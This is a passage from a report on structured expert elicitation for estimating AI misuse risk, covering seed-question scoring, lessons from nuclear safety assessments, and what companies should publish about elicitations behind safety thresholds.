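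| Cybercrime losses reported next year | Judgment of attempts and harm | Changes in reporting affect the figure too |
| Terrorist attacks in a region next year | Judgment of attackers' behaviour | Ordinary attacks may have little in common with catastrophic ones |

Test scores are the easiest to obtain. Lorenz and Fritz use them to check panels of simulated experts, reasoning that an estimator who fails on verifiable answers shouldn't be trusted on others. Passing this check is only a minimum requirement, because the inference gap remains.

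Trial results come closest to the quantity a company needs. Before a trial like Active Site's publishes its results, organisers could ask experts for the 5%, 50% and 95% values of the share of novices who complete each task, with and without a model, and of the number of days they need. One trial might supply a dozen questions. But if its participants were unusually clumsy, all the success rates would be low together, so the dozen questions would carry only as much information as far fewer independent ones. Under Calleo's assumptions, if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a thousand of them carry no more information than about 15 independent ones. A company would do better to take a few questions from each of several trials.

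Misuse also depends on how many people want to cause harm, which looks harder for experts to estimate well. Colson and Cooke cite the view that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour. One of the studies Calleo reanalysed supports this. Researchers gave experts on political violence 21 seed questions, mostly about the number of attacks and conflicts in different regions and periods. All 15 experts who answered every question scored below 0.001, and the standard method gave 98% of the weight to one of them. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions were worth only about 11 independent ones. Correcting for this raised the scores considerably, but the panel was still judged poorly calibrated.

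Nobody has shown that skill on any of these questions carries over to rare catastrophes. The forecasters who best predicted the Active Site trial gave somewhat lower estimates of outbreak risk than the others, but we can't tell whether they were closer to the truth. It seems more defensible to score experts separately for each step of a risk model. A biologist who predicts trial results well could then get more weight on uplift without also getting more weight on the number of terrorists.

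### Experience from nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem decades earlier, when they had to estimate the probability of reactor accidents that had never happened. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgment, documenting its procedure and opening it to scientific review. Colson and Cooke write that this revealed large differences between the experts, which led researchers to ask how to check such judgments. Much of the later work on elicitation grew out of that question.

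Several hundred experts spent several years estimating hundreds of quantities for the commission's thorough 1990 assessment of five nuclear plants, according to Lorenz and Fritz. A reactor stays much the same over that time, and its pumps and valves fail often enough to provide data, but a company assessing a new AI model has neither advantage.

AI companies could still copy part of the approach. The baseline, the number of potential attackers and the harm per attack don't change completely with every new model, so a standing panel could estimate them once a year, preferably for all the companies together, using seed questions and several rounds. Each company would then need new estimates only of its own model's uplift and safeguards before a release. Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for their own cyber calculations, and say that a mature version should replace them with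 estimates from an IDEA panel, along with data from incidents and tests.

### What an elicitation should publish

Organisers of expert elicitations often publish too little about their methods for outsiders to judge them. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 submissions from drug and device companies to the British agency that assesses new treatments. Of these, 23 relied on some form of expert elicitation, but only four gave specific details of the method, such as the questionnaire.

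To let outsiders check an estimate behind a safety threshold, a company should publish:

- the exact questions, answer scales and definitions, and any numbers the experts saw before answering
- how it chose the experts, how many declined or dropped out, and what financial or personal ties they have to the company
- every expert's answers in every round, under a code instead of a name, with their reasons
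- the seed questions, their answers and each expert's scores
- the rule for combining answers, with proof that the company chose it in advance, and the results under other rules
- any answers it excluded, changed or followed up, and why
- which numbers came from the experts and which from the company's own analysts.

Some of this could help an attacker, especially experts' reasons for thinking a method would work. The company could remove those passages and show them to an independent reviewer. The numbers alone rarely reveal anything dangerous. If the panel is small, colleagues may be able to guess who gave which answer, so the company should tell experts before they start what it will publish.

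Saeri and colleagues come close to this standard. They published their data, their reasons for each design decision and the changes they made after testing the survey on six people. One change raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, which left losses between those two figures without a category. The detailed documentation also lets readers find a mistake. The main text defines consensus as more than 60% of experts choosing the median answer, but the supplement says more than 50%. Readers can download the answers and check whether this difference affects the results.
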